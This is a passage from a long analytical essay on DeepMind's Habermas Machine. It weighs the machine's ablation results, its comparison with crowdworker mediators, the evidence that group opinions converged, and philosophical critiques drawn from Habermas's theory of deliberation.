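Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine with all four combinations of fine-tuning and the simulated election. They report the results for each version in the supplementary materials, not the main text. In a later summary, Tessler, Evans and colleagues write that the simulated election was "most responsible" for the statements that groups endorsed highly. The summary gives no effect sizes, so the election might have accounted for nearly all of the effect or only slightly more of it than fine-tuning.

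The two studies can both be right, because in 2022 Bakker and colleagues didn't test selection with a model they hadn't fine-tuned. They measured the effect of fine-tuning on single drafts, then the effect of selection on drafts that fine-tuning had already improved.

The order matters if both components help by getting rid of bad drafts. Suppose a quarter of the ordinary model's drafts are good, fine-tuning raises this to three quarters, and the election always picks a good draft if there is one.

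| | One draft | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 25% | 99% |
| Fine-tuned model | 75% | Almost 100% |

Which component appears to contribute more can depend on which is added first. In an invented example where the election makes no mistakes, as real ones do, adding fine-tuning first gains 50 points and selection then adds 25, while adding selection first gains 74 points and fine-tuning then adds almost nothing.

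The election had also changed by 2024. Its reward model learned from rankings instead of agreement ratings and used data from more people, and the Schulze method replaced the average score. If its predictions improved, selection would have become more valuable. The published summaries can't show how much of the difference comes from these changes and how much from the missing combination.

Fine-tuning probably matters less for the writing today than it did for Chinchilla, which had only learned to predict text, because current models already follow instructions and write clearly. The election could still be useful if these models' drafts take different positions. Predicting the votes may still need special training, since the small reward model predicted them better than a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro.

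### The machine against human mediators

Ablations compare the machine only with weaker versions of itself. Bakker and colleagues also asked participants in groups of four to rate three of the forerunner's statements and the other three members' written opinions. Participants gave the statements a higher average rating than the opinions 78% of the time, and preferred the best statement to the best opinion 65% of the time. But the opinions weren't written as compromises, so this was an easy test for the forerunner.

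In a harder test, Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators. They recruited 439 people in 75 groups of about six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators received training in writing group statements and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. These bonuses could raise their pay by about half. In each of four rounds, the other members read one statement from the mediator and one from the machine.

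Participants preferred the machine's statement in 56% of comparisons and the mediator's in 44%. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) gives the 56% as the share of participants who preferred the machine, but the two shares can differ because one person could prefer the machine's statement on taxes and the mediator's on prisons. Participants also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated their quality higher. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.36 times as great for endorsement and about 1.54 times as great for quality.

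This advantage is real but modest, because the machine would win only about five out of nine comparisons. Tessler, Evans and colleagues call human mediators "competitive with the AI" in groups of up to five.

The mediators were crowdworkers with brief training, not professionals, and the experiment gave them little chance to mediate. A professional can meet each party several times, ask the reasons for a demand and test a proposal in private before making it. These mediators read a few paragraphs of opinion and wrote a statement. The experiment therefore tests the machine against ordinary people at writing a statement, and provides very little evidence of how it would compare with a skilled mediator who could talk to the group.

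Neither the machine nor the mediators had a critique round. That round improves the machine's statements, but it would also have let the mediators learn what the group disliked and try again, so nobody knows which would have gained more.

The machine also had the advantage of choosing from 16 drafts. It led the crowdworker mediators in endorsement by 0.31 on the log-odds scale, and in 2022 selection alone had added 0.26 on new topics. If selection helped the machine as much, a single draft from its fine-tuned model would have done only slightly better than a mediator's. This is a rough guess, because the systems and participants were different.

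Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that a human mediator could use the machine's statements as drafts and edit them. Their experiment did not test this arrangement, which would be a more realistic comparison for the machine than an unaided crowdworker.

### Longer statements and outside raters

The machine's statements averaged 126 words, and the mediators' averaged 105. Length affected participants' rankings, endorsement ratings and quality ratings, so part of the machine's lead may come from its longer statements. Tessler and colleagues anticipated this problem and tried several ways of getting mediators to write more during pilot tests.

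Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more after a statistical adjustment for length. The article's main text reports the adjusted result only for endorsement, so it doesn't show whether the machine's statements also kept their lead in rankings and quality.

Adjusting for length may not be justified. A longer statement on the retirement age might cover both the cost of pensions and the strain of manual work, which would give a participant who cares about manual work a good reason to prefer it, or it might only repeat itself. The adjustment treats both cases alike. Giving the machine and the mediators the same word limit would be a cleaner test, because both would have to select what to include.

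Tessler and colleagues also asked 155 people from outside the groups to rate the statements on nine qualities. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, more logical and better at capturing the majority's view than the mediators' statements. They thought the mediators' statements were more likely to express the writer's own opinion. They saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarizing.

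The result for clarity and information is the most reliable. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as each of the others about two to four times in a hundred, and since the study tested nine qualities, it wouldn't be surprising if one of these were a fluke.

The article's one-page summary lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages with outside judges, but those judges found no difference in how fairly the statements summarized the group's opinions. The nearest support is their impression that the machine's statements contained less of the writer's own view. This is a kind of impartiality that a mediator chosen from the group might well struggle to achieve, but a statement without its writer's opinion can still leave out someone else's.

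Palomo Hernández responds similarly to the designers' claim that the machine avoids mediator bias, arguing that people disagree about what counts as bias and that an accurate summary of a group's opinions can still reproduce whatever is undesirable in them.

### Better fit, better writing or both

The experiments give two explanations for why participants endorse the machine's statements, and both are probably right.

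Participants may endorse the machine's statements partly because they fit the group's existing views. Participants agreed less with the forerunner's statements when it hadn't received their opinions. Good writing may also matter, since outside raters, whose opinions the machine had never received, found its statements clearer than the human mediators'. Bakker and colleagues, who built the forerunner, say they don't know exactly why people preferred its statements, which might simply have been more sensible in general.

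An experiment could show what the simulated election contributes by changing whose ballots it uses. For half of the groups, the ballots would be predicted from the members' own opinions, and for the other half, they would be predicted for strangers who had discussed the same question. In both cases, the drafts would be based on the group's own opinions. If participants endorsed both kinds of winner equally, the election would mainly be finding statements that most people like. If they endorsed the winners chosen with their own predicted ballots more strongly, it would be finding statements that suit the particular group.

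Participants' endorsement would support the aggregation claim if they preferred a statement because it fit the group's views better, but only partly if they preferred it because it was better written. Clear writing may express those views more exactly, but a pleasant style can also win agreement for a statement that represents them no better.

Neither is evidence that the Habermas Machine improves reflection. In the smoking example, one of the participants who strongly agreed had written that the home is a private space where people should make their own decisions. The statement repeated this almost word for word, so that participant had every reason to endorse it but was given no new argument to consider. The statement also didn't answer the participant who wanted a ban because smoking puts pressure on the health service.

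People can endorse a statement without agreeing on the issue. Tessler and colleagues point out that participants may accept a statement as the result of a fair process, or as a report of "settled disagreement". Everyone in a divided group could agree that "some of us would lower the voting age and others would not". That statement would be useful to an organizer who wants an accurate record, but everyone would endorse it even if nobody had considered the other side's reasons.

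Participants in the 2022 ablation read statements from all four versions, and those in the mediator experiment read one from each side. This is a good way to compare statements, since the same person judges them all, but if a participant then thinks differently about the issue, nobody can tell which statement was responsible.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* says that critics of the system often object to relying on endorsement alone, and that participants should be able to trace and contest how a system represents their contributions. This would make the process more accountable, but wouldn't measure whether anyone's judgment had improved.

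In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) used a task with a correct answer. Groups of three chatted online about which of three candidates to hire. Each member had some facts the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining them. In some groups, a language model summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued for alternatives. The model was not given the answer. Groups with this help unanimously chose the best candidate 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for groups without it.

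Even this measure depends on agreement as well as judgment, because a group counted as correct only if all three members agreed, and the model also made unanimous votes much more likely. But a greater willingness to agree wouldn't explain why members also shared more of their private facts about the best candidate when the model addressed the whole group (2.3 on average instead of 1.7).

Most political questions have no correct answer, but researchers can test whether people have learned facts relevant to them. They could give each member of a Habermas Machine group a different fact about compulsory voting, such as the size of the fine in one country or the change in turnout in another, and test after the session how many of the other members' facts each person had learned. Comparing groups that read statements chosen by the simulated election with groups that read single drafts would show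 whether the election, the component that contributes most to endorsement, also helps people learn from one another.

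## Whether participants change their own views, and why

The Habermas Machine's designers measured participants' views on the issue separately from their opinions of the group statement, by comparing group agreement before and after the session.

A group of five that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. The score rises to 100 if the dissenter changes sides and to 80 if the dissenter only becomes neutral. It falls to 20 if one of the four joins the dissenter instead.

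The score depends only on which side people are on. One person's move from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" leaves it unchanged, but a move from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" can raise it by 40 points.

### How far opinions moved

Tessler and colleagues found that group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main cohorts, or about eight on average. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so one such switch in every five discussions would produce the average rise. The share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first cohort, and by similar amounts in the other two.

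At the end of each round, participants reported whether their view had changed. They said it had moved closer to the group's opinion in 30.1% of cases, hadn't changed in 60.3%, and had changed in some other way in 4.6%. When they chose the text that best expressed their current view, they picked the final group statement 66.6% of the time and their own original opinion 33.3%.

If participants reported no change in 60.3% of cases and preferred the group statement in 66.6%, they must have done both in at least 27%. In those cases, they thought the group statement expressed their unchanged view better than the paragraph they had written, which is good evidence for the aggregation claim. The roughly one in three cases where participants thought their view had changed are the most relevant to the reflection claim.

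### Reading opinions instead of group statements

Opinions can converge just because researchers ask the same question twice. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied two large online deliberative polls, in which people answer a survey, read balanced briefings, discuss the issues in small groups and with experts, and answer the survey again. Control groups only answered the two surveys, but their opinions still became less spread out on 69 of 71 questions in the 2022 poll and 43 of 44 in the 2023 poll.

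Tessler and colleagues therefore recruited another 372 people, in 75 groups, for comparison. These participants wrote opinions as usual but then rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Group agreement fell by 0.5 points, with a standard error of one point, which is precise enough to rule out a rise anywhere near eight points.

Writing an opinion, reading other people's reasons and answering twice were therefore not enough to bring these groups together. This is the best evidence that the mediated procedure itself changed people's positions. But the two kinds of session differed in several ways, and the researchers recruited the comparison group separately instead of randomly assigning people from one pool.

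| | Main experiments | Opinion exposure | Human mediators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants read one another's opinions | No | Yes | No |
| Participants read group statements | Yes, by the machine | No | Yes, one by the machine and one by a mediator |
| Critique round | Yes | No | No |
| Group agreement | Rose by about eight points | Didn't change | Rose similarly when the mediator's statement won |

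The opinion-exposure groups had no text that combined their views and no chance to criticize or revise one. They also read rough paragraphs by other participants, while the main groups read polished statements. Any of these differences could explain the result.

The article's summary says people in the comparison group "directly exchanged views, unmediated", which suggests a conversation, but they could not answer questions or reply to objections. Opinions can converge in an ordinary discussion without an AI mediator. In *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups*, group members discussed moral dilemmas, and their private ratings varied less afterward. That comparison does not control for the effect of answering twice, but it is a reason not to conclude that people need a mediator to converge.

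In the human-mediator experiment, groups also converged in the rounds that a mediator's statement won, so Tessler and colleagues suggest that caucus mediation may cause the convergence, whoever does the mediating. But this is weak evidence that human-written statements have the same effect as the machine's, because participants read both before choosing, and the machine's statement could have influenced even those who preferred the mediator's.

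### Movement toward the majority

Group agreement can rise whichever side gains supporters. In rounds that began with disagreement, the initial majority grew 29 to 32% of the time, depending on the cohort. The minority also won people over fairly often, growing 20 to 26% of the time.

But these percentages understate how much more likely dissenters were to change their minds. If everyone in a group split four to one had the same small chance of switching sides, the minority would gain members much more often, because four people could join it and only one could leave. In the experiments, the majority gained members more often. Some of the gains on both sides may have come from undecided participants, so the figures don't give an exact switching rate for each person.

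Participants' ratings also moved toward the majority's position on average. Tessler and colleagues call this parallel belief updating, in which people with different starting points move in the same direction. They distinguish it from convergence, which could happen if two sides met in the middle.

The critiques gave minority opinions more weight in the revised statements, but participants' own positions shifted toward the majority. Dissenters may find it easier to accept the majority's position once the statement acknowledges their objection. If so, revisions that represent the minority better could also make the minority smaller.

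Moving toward the majority can be reasonable, because someone who learns that most of the group disagrees with them has a reason to check their own view, especially on a question of fact. But knowing how many people hold a view is a poor substitute for knowing why they hold it, and participants could only infer from the statements how the group was divided.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

In most of the experiments, different groups discussed different questions, so the researchers couldn't tell whether separate groups would move in the same direction. They designed the virtual citizens' assembly to find out. The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that helps run such assemblies, recruited the 200 members to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. In April and May 2023, every group discussed the same nine questions, three each week, without hearing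 from experts.

Group agreement rose here too. On several questions, opinion across the whole assembly also shifted:

| Position | Support before | Support after | Evidence that ratings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | Strong |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Weaker |
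| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Weaker |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Weaker |

Opposition to universal free childcare from birth grew from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings could easily be due to chance. Opinion on Brexit didn't change. According to the GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), a report on a talk by two of the designers, Tessler described the shifts in opinion as small but significant and said deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected.

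These analyses were exploratory, and testing nine questions makes a chance result more likely. The shifts on prisons and asylum remain statistically significant after correcting for this, but the three weaker ones may not. The assembly also had no comparison group that answered the same questions twice without a session in between. The opinion-exposure groups can't serve as that comparison, because average opinion can shift even when agreement within groups stays steady.

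On asylum, only 39% of participants supported easier entry at the start, so movement toward each group's majority can't easily explain the result, although many of the others may have been undecided. Tessler and colleagues connect the shared shifts to Habermas's idea that people who debate freely will tend to reach a common position. If some arguments are better than others, separate groups should find the same ones persuasive.

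The same model wrote the statements for every group, so the dozens of discussions were not independent. If Chinchilla's statements tended to describe prison reform in appealing terms, they could have moved all of the groups in the same direction without giving any of them a good reason to change their views.

One way to assess a change in participants' views is to check whether well-informed people move the same way. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx do this in a benchmark called DeliberationBench. They had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading language models, and judged the models' influence against opinion changes in four deliberative polls. If a British deliberative poll with briefings and experts also increased support for reducing the prison population, the shift in the virtual assembly would look less like a product of the model. But a participant can reach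 the same position as an informed person without understanding the reasons for it.

### Two tests for slanted statements

Tessler and colleagues ran two tests to check whether slanted statements had caused the shifts. For the main cohorts, they used their text embeddings to calculate the share of each group's statements that fell on the majority's side of the group's median opinion. They then tested whether participants moved further toward the majority in groups where this share was higher.

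There was no clear relationship. The estimate was 0.058 with a standard error of 0.07, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.08 to 0.20.

For the virtual assembly, they used the share of statements on the "agree" side of the median instead of the majority's side, and tested whether it predicted the proportion of group members who moved toward agreeing. The estimate was 0.11, again with a standard error of 0.07, so the interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.25.

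Neither result rules out an effect of slant. Suppose the second estimate means that going from no statements on the "agree" side to all of them would raise the proportion who move that way by 11 percentage points, with the top of the interval at 25 points. Going from evenly balanced statements to all "agree" statements is half that distance, so the data would allow an effect of up to about 12 points. That is about as large as the total rise in support for easier asylum, which was 12 points, so the test provides only weak reassurance that slant didn't cause the rise.

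The tests may also underestimate the effect of slant. The embeddings measure a statement's position imperfectly, and this kind of error usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is. The tests also rely on differences between groups, so they would miss a slant if every group's statements leaned equally far toward "agree". And a statement exactly at the median can still favour one side by giving two persuasive reasons for it and a weak one for the other.

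The researchers looked for one kind of bias and didn't find clear evidence of it. This doesn't fully support the statement in the article's summary that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI".

An experiment with live discussion shows how an AI system can influence a group's decision without anyone intending it to. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide a donation budget among charities. In the larger of their two studies, 675 people discussed the budget both with and without a facilitator running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The facilitator didn't significantly increase agreement, perhaps because agreement was already high.

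The facilitator did change where the money went. Participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than in unassisted discussions when the facilitator followed one set of instructions, and 3.8 points less with another. The transcripts suggest that the facilitator made unusual proposals more prominent by repeating and formalizing them. The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, and the Habermas Machine works differently from this facilitator. But comparing assisted with unassisted discussions is a more direct test than checking for slanted wording, because it can reveal an influence that researchers hadn't thought to look for.

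### Good reasons or conformity

Participants may have changed their opinions because they read good reasons, went along with the group, found a fluent text persuasive, or tried to give the researchers the result they wanted. The opinion-exposure experiment separates the effect of the mediated procedure from the effects of answering twice and of simply reading other people's opinions, but it doesn't distinguish between these four explanations.

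The claim that the Habermas Machine improves reflection would be best supported if participants changed their views because they read good reasons. A participant who opposes easier asylum because of the cost might change her mind after reading that asylum seekers could pay taxes if they were allowed to work. But participants in the opinion-exposure groups also read one another's reasons, and their groups didn't converge. If reasons explain the difference, the statements must have contained a better selection of them or made them easier to understand.

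Goyal and colleagues provide some evidence that reasons matter in live discussions. They analyzed transcripts from another deliberative poll, with 617 participants in 116 groups. When speakers in a group expressed more support for a proposal, the group's opinion tended to move in its favor, even among members who hadn't spoken about it. The relationship was stronger when speakers justified their points better, but whether the points were new made no clear difference.

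The researchers had a language model score justification by whether a statement included examples or anecdotes, so a story about one unrepresentative family would score well. The analysis is also correlational, so people may have expressed support because the briefing had already changed their minds.

Goyal and colleagues suggest another way to look for reconsideration: checking whether the order of participants' opinions, from least to most supportive, changes. If everyone moves halfway toward the average, opinions converge but their order stays the same. That pattern could reflect conformity, or the tendency of extreme answers to become less extreme when people answer again. If some skeptics become supporters and some supporters become skeptics, the order changes, which fits better with people responding to arguments.

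They measure this with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of participants:

τ = share of pairs that keep their order − share of pairs that reverse it

A value of 1 means that nobody changed places. In the 2022 poll, the median was 0.248 for people who deliberated and 0.296 for the control group. This means that about 62% of pairs kept their order after deliberation, compared with 65% without it. The difference was small but appeared on 69 of the 71 questions.

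Careless answers also change the order of a participant's ratings, so a low τ means little on its own. Researchers could calculate τ for the virtual citizens' assembly, where everyone answered the same nine questions, but they would need to compare it with τ for a control group of similar people who rated the same position statements twice with no session in between.

Participants may conform to the group even though they take part privately. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that participants who never interact directly have less reason to say what others want to hear. In the surveys, participants "almost never felt unwanted pressure" to adopt a particular view, but people can conform without feeling pressured. A participant who reads a statement that has won the group's vote may assume that the others have settled the matter and change her view to match.

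The opinion-exposure groups provide some evidence against the simplest form of conformity. Their members could see which side had more people, yet they didn't move toward it overall. But dissenters in those groups could also see whether anyone agreed with them. In a group split three to two, reading the other dissenter's opinion might help someone hold out, while a single group statement can make the rest of the group look united.

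Conformity and better judgment can also increase together. In a study by Córdova and colleagues, hiring groups helped by a language model sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate and chose the best candidate more often. So evidence that people became more willing to agree doesn't show that they stopped thinking.

### Fluent writing and the wish to please

A short text written by a language model can change readers' attitudes even when it doesn't represent a group's views. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), researchers showed 2,004 people mock search results on four publicly debated topics. Those who saw an AI-generated summary reported attitudes closer to its position than those who saw no summary. The summaries also contained information, so this doesn't show that their writing style was responsible. But the main Habermas Machine groups read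 several AI-written texts per question, while the opinion-exposure groups read none.

Participants may also have trusted the statements because a machine wrote them. In a May 2025 letter to *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg worry that participants saw the system as objective because they misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method, according to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people may examine a statement less critically if they think it is neutral, and may judge the same words differently depending on whether they think a person or a machine wrote them.

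Participants in the main experiments knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and knowing this could have affected them. Views also converged in rounds that human mediators won, which is slight evidence against this explanation, but those participants had read a machine-written statement too. Researchers could test the idea by giving everyone the same statement and telling half of them that a person wrote it. If the label affected how much people changed their views, trust in the machine would be part of the explanation.

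The results on Brexit and childcare suggest that people don't simply adopt whatever a fluent text recommends. But they don't rule out that style persuades people, because those with firm views may resist both well-written and well-reasoned texts. Participants may also have already heard all the arguments about Brexit.

Participants may report changes in their views to please the researchers, because the purpose of a session is easy to guess. They help to improve a group statement, choose between versions of it, and then answer a survey that lists "closer to the group opinion" as a possible change in their view. A cooperative participant might conclude that the researchers hope for agreement. The opinion-exposure groups also rated the position statements twice, but rating other people's opinions gives less of a hint that the aim is to agree, so comparison with these groups can't remove this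 influence.

A wish to please probably doesn't explain all of the change. Participants reported no change in most cases, and a general wish to please would not easily explain why they came to support having fewer prisoners but did not change their views on Brexit. Still, the average rise of eight points is small enough that a few participants who wanted to please could account for much of it.

### When opinions change and whether they last

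Measuring opinions more often would help to separate the explanations. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,173 Americans to rate a policy before and after a seven-minute individual task, and again after discussing it in groups of three. For the task, some participants used a chatbot that asked about their reasoning, some answered similar questions in writing, and some watched an unrelated video.

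Opinions changed after the individual task among participants who used the chatbot, and after the group discussion in the other two conditions. The early change can't be conformity to the group, because the chatbot users hadn't met their group yet. They could still have been trying to please the researchers or responding to hints from the chatbot.

The Habermas Machine experiments measured participants' positions only at the beginning and end of a session. Researchers could see when views change by also asking for ratings after participants write their opinions, after they read the first statements and after they write their critiques. Repeated ratings could affect the answers, so researchers would need to give the extra questions to a randomly chosen part of the sample.

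A follow-up after several weeks would show whether the changes last. *Beyond Polarization*, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* and Li and colleagues' experiment all study live discussions, so none of them repeats the Habermas Machine procedure or shows how long its effects last. The virtual citizens' assembly met for three weeks but moved on to new questions each time, although the researchers could easily have asked its members about prisons again in the third week.

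If participants only went along with the group or tried to please the researchers, any change in their views should fade after the session. A lasting change would be harder to explain that way, but it could still come from a persuasive text rather than a good reason. To find out which, researchers would also have to ask participants what changed their minds and test whether they could defend that reason against an objection they hadn't seen.

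## What theories of deliberation require and the design leaves out

In Habermas's theory of deliberation, the central activity is defending reasons against other people's objections, and participants in a Habermas Machine session never have to do this. Tessler and colleagues write that the theory inspired the machine, but they describe its goal as "maximizing group approval ratings", which is less demanding than what Habermas had in mind.

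### Reasons and the freedom to say no

Habermas (1929–2026) set out the theory in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that he thought anyone who says something to another person claims three things at once: that it is true, that it is right by the norms that apply, and that the speaker means it. Speakers also implicitly promise to back these claims with reasons if asked, and the listener is free to answer yes or no.

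Suppose a committee member says, "We should fine people who don't vote." A colleague could reply that fines won't raise turnout, that the state has no right to compel anyone to vote, or that the speaker only wants to help one party. Each reply disputes a different claim, and the first speaker now owes the colleague a reason.

People engage in communicative action when they coordinate what they do by making claims that others can accept or reject for reasons. Habermas contrasted it with strategic action, in which people try to influence others to get the result they want. A campaign manager who tests ten slogans and prints the one that wins the most votes is acting strategically, even if the slogan is true.

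When people dispute a claim and ordinary talk breaks down, they have to switch to what Habermas called discourse, an argument that aims to convince everyone by reasons. He borrowed some sample rules for it from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

- Everyone who can speak and act may take part.
- Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
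- Nobody may use coercion to stop others from exercising these rights.

Participants must also say only what they believe, and either justify it on request or explain why they won't. Only the "unforced force of the better argument" should then persuade anyone.

For Habermas, agreement helps show that a norm is valid only under idealized conditions. In his later formulation, a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. If five people accept a speed limit because they are tired of arguing, their agreement doesn't show that the limit passes this test.

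No real discussion fully meets these conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most commentators also think Habermas failed to prove one of his main claims, that strategic action depends on communicative action. A procedure can therefore depart from his theory without being a bad one. But his rules also have a more modest justification that doesn't depend on the rest of the theory, which is that people who have to answer objections are more likely to find the mistakes in their own reasons. If that is true, a procedure without objections and answers lacks one of the main ways discussion could improve people's judgments.

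### Who answers whom in a session

Participants in a Habermas Machine session do give reasons, but always to the machine.

| Stage | Who gives reasons to whom | Who can challenge them |
|---|---|---|
| Writing opinions | Each participant, to the machine | Nobody, because the others never see the opinions |
| Reading the first statements | The generative model's text gives reasons to everyone | Each participant, but only by criticizing the winner |
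| Ranking | Nobody | Nobody |
| Writing critiques | Each participant, to the machine | Nobody, because the others never see the critiques |
| Reading the revisions | The generative model's text gives reasons to everyone | Nobody, except by voting against them |

A session follows some of Habermas's rules better than many meetings do. Everyone gets the same five minutes to write, nobody can interrupt, and participants can introduce any assertion or express any need. People at a town hall often have these rights formally but can't use them because the most talkative people take up the time.

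The design does much worse on the right to question any assertion. Suppose a participant opposes lowering the voting age because she thinks no country lets people vote at 16. In a meeting, someone might tell her that Austria does, but in a session her claim goes only to the machine. The others can correct it if it appears in the winning statement, but otherwise she keeps her mistaken belief.

The simulated election probably makes such corrections rarer. A draft that contains a disputed claim will tend to rank lower with the people who dispute it, so a less controversial draft is more likely to win. The claims that most need an answer may therefore be dropped from the text before anyone can answer them, even though some people still believe them.

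Nobody in the group can explain why the group statement says what it does, either. When a committee secretary drafts a statement, members can ask the secretary what a sentence means and why it is there. In the session on compulsory voting, the winning statement called for non-coercive measures that no participant had proposed. Even if participants could have questioned one another, none of them could have explained why the statement included those measures.

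Monti makes a related argument about chatbots in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. Chatbots produce fluent language and influence how people form their intentions, but they aren't communicative agents in Habermas's sense, so the influence isn't reciprocal. Better explanations of how a model works would only partly solve this problem. People may still make a group statement their own by endorsing it, as they arguably do when they sign a text that a lawyer wrote for them. Even then, they haven't given one another any reasons for endorsing it.

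The system's choice among drafts also looks more like strategic than communicative action. A human mediator who wrote 16 versions of a proposal and handed over the one that people were most likely to approve of, for whatever reason, would be acting much like the campaign manager with the slogans. Participants know that the procedure is meant to find a statement they can endorse, so this doesn't make it dishonest, and many of Habermas's critics deny that strategic action has to be selfish. The designers also gave good argument some weight by training the generative model on statements that participants had rated highly for quality. But when one draft is better argued and another is more agreeable, the simulated election picks whichever the reward model predicts the group will prefer.

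### Whether the design overrates agreement

Habermas told the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and that his name was apparently being used for promotion, according to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025). The European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025) reports that DeepMind used the name without his approval. DeepMind responded that it had no plans to use the name for any future project or service.

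According to Palomo Hernández, the misunderstanding might be that the designers treat agreement as something deliberation should produce. They call it "a prerequisite to act collectively". Habermas thought that people who argue must be open to reaching agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their views. But he didn't think a discussion has to end in agreement, and in a 2022 article he called consensus "unattainable". He wrote there that political disputes are valuable because they let people improve their beliefs and get closer to correct solutions.

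Suppose two people argue about prisons for an hour. Each gives up a bad argument, but they still disagree as much as they did at the start. On Habermas's view, the discussion may have been worthwhile, even though the group agreement score would not change.

Palomo Hernández adds two requirements that the design fails to meet. Fallibility means that people can always reopen an outcome, and reflexivity means that they can challenge anything, including the procedure. A participant who thinks the group is discussing the wrong question can say so in the opinion box, but the question stays the same. Participants also cannot decide to change the voting rule or talk to one another.

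The machine always returns a winning statement, but participants can still give it the lowest rating, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that "a plurality of views may persist" after deliberation. Palomo Hernández therefore goes too far in writing that the machine excludes the possibility of ending without an explicit agreement. The objection is stronger against how the designers measured success. They trained and compared versions of the machine largely by how much people liked the statements, so a statement that helped a group understand its disagreement could easily lose to one that made the disagreement less visible.

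Some theorists would object to the goal of agreement itself. Chantal Mouffe, for example, regards conflict as a permanent part of politics. Palomo Hernández, following the political theorist Patchen Markell's reading of Habermas, thinks Mouffe's position is closer to Habermas's than it seems, because people who aim at agreement in his sense must also be free to contest whatever they have agreed on.

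### Private opinions and divided labour

Palomo Hernández also objects that the design confines participation to a private space, and argues that participants who change their positions aren't responding to their peers, but have had a potential agreement imposed on them by the machine, based on a prediction of what they will find acceptable. "Imposed" is too strong, since participants vote on the statements and most reported that their views hadn't changed. But those who did change their views had no chance to test the new position against a person who rejected it.

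The private setting also leaves out parties, unions and campaign groups, which carry arguments between small discussions and the wider public. For this reason, Palomo Hernández doubts that adding participants would make the procedure much more democratic. If 10,000 people each send a paragraph to a machine, the result may represent them well, but they haven't debated the issue in public.

Another objection is that the machine takes over work that people would do in a meeting. Palomo Hernández draws on the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli, who argues that automation copies the division of labour, splitting a complex process into small tasks to make each one cheaper. In a session, participants give their opinions and rate the results, but the machine combines the opinions. To do this themselves, participants would have to understand one another's positions. Palomo Hernández concludes that the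 participant becomes a "political patient" instead of a political agent.

This matters less if the machine replaces an opinion poll, where people only tick a box, than if it replaces a citizens' assembly, where members do far more than the machine's participants, who write a paragraph and a critique. Palomo Hernández grants that many of the criticisms also apply to other organized forms of deliberation, but argues that AI reproduces or worsens their limitations.

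Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but worries about using it to generate consensus. The concerns are the nature of the agreement, its moral inclusivity and people's practical autonomy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes Volpe as arguing that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation as communicative autonomy, which people lose if they can't contest how a system represents their views.

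The conflict is clearest when someone refuses to agree. In Habermas's theory, agreement is valuable because the listener could have refused and demanded a reason. Participants in a session can also refuse, by ranking a statement last or criticizing it, but the system then uses their refusal to write a text they are more likely to accept. The critics may get a concession, as the minority's greater weight in the revised statements suggests, but nobody tells them why they are wrong or admits that they are right.

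People who bargain also make concessions without changing their minds. Habermas accepted that some disputes can only end in compromise, although he preferred a settlement that people could justify to one another. A good group statement may be a fair compromise by his standards. In that case it would support the aggregation claim without supporting or weakening the reflection claim.

Inclusivity matters because Habermas's test covers everyone a norm might affect. Members of the virtual citizens' assembly discussed whether to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK, but the sample was drawn from the UK population and so excluded people waiting abroad. Most elections and assemblies have the same gap. Tessler, Evans and colleagues argue that critics who value face-to-face discussion should also consider what people lose when they can't take part, and that a system able to handle very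 large groups could include more of those affected. This is a good reason to accept some loss of depth in return for wider participation, but it doesn't show that the added participants will think more carefully about the issue.

Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in Communications of the ACM that isolated people who interact only with a machine are not deliberating at all. In his view, much of the value of deliberation comes from the friction the machine removes, because disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand the values behind a position. Sætra also points out that the experiments didn't measure whether participants came to respect, trust or empathize with one another. The machine could find wording that everyone accepts without addressing the underlying tension.

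Tessler, Evans and colleagues concede that the design largely lacks trust, empathy and reciprocity, and that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if they don't trust one another. They leave open whether a group needs these qualities to write a good proposal. It may not, but the answer wouldn't settle whether the loss of friction makes people's judgments worse, because a group can write a good proposal without its members understanding one another.

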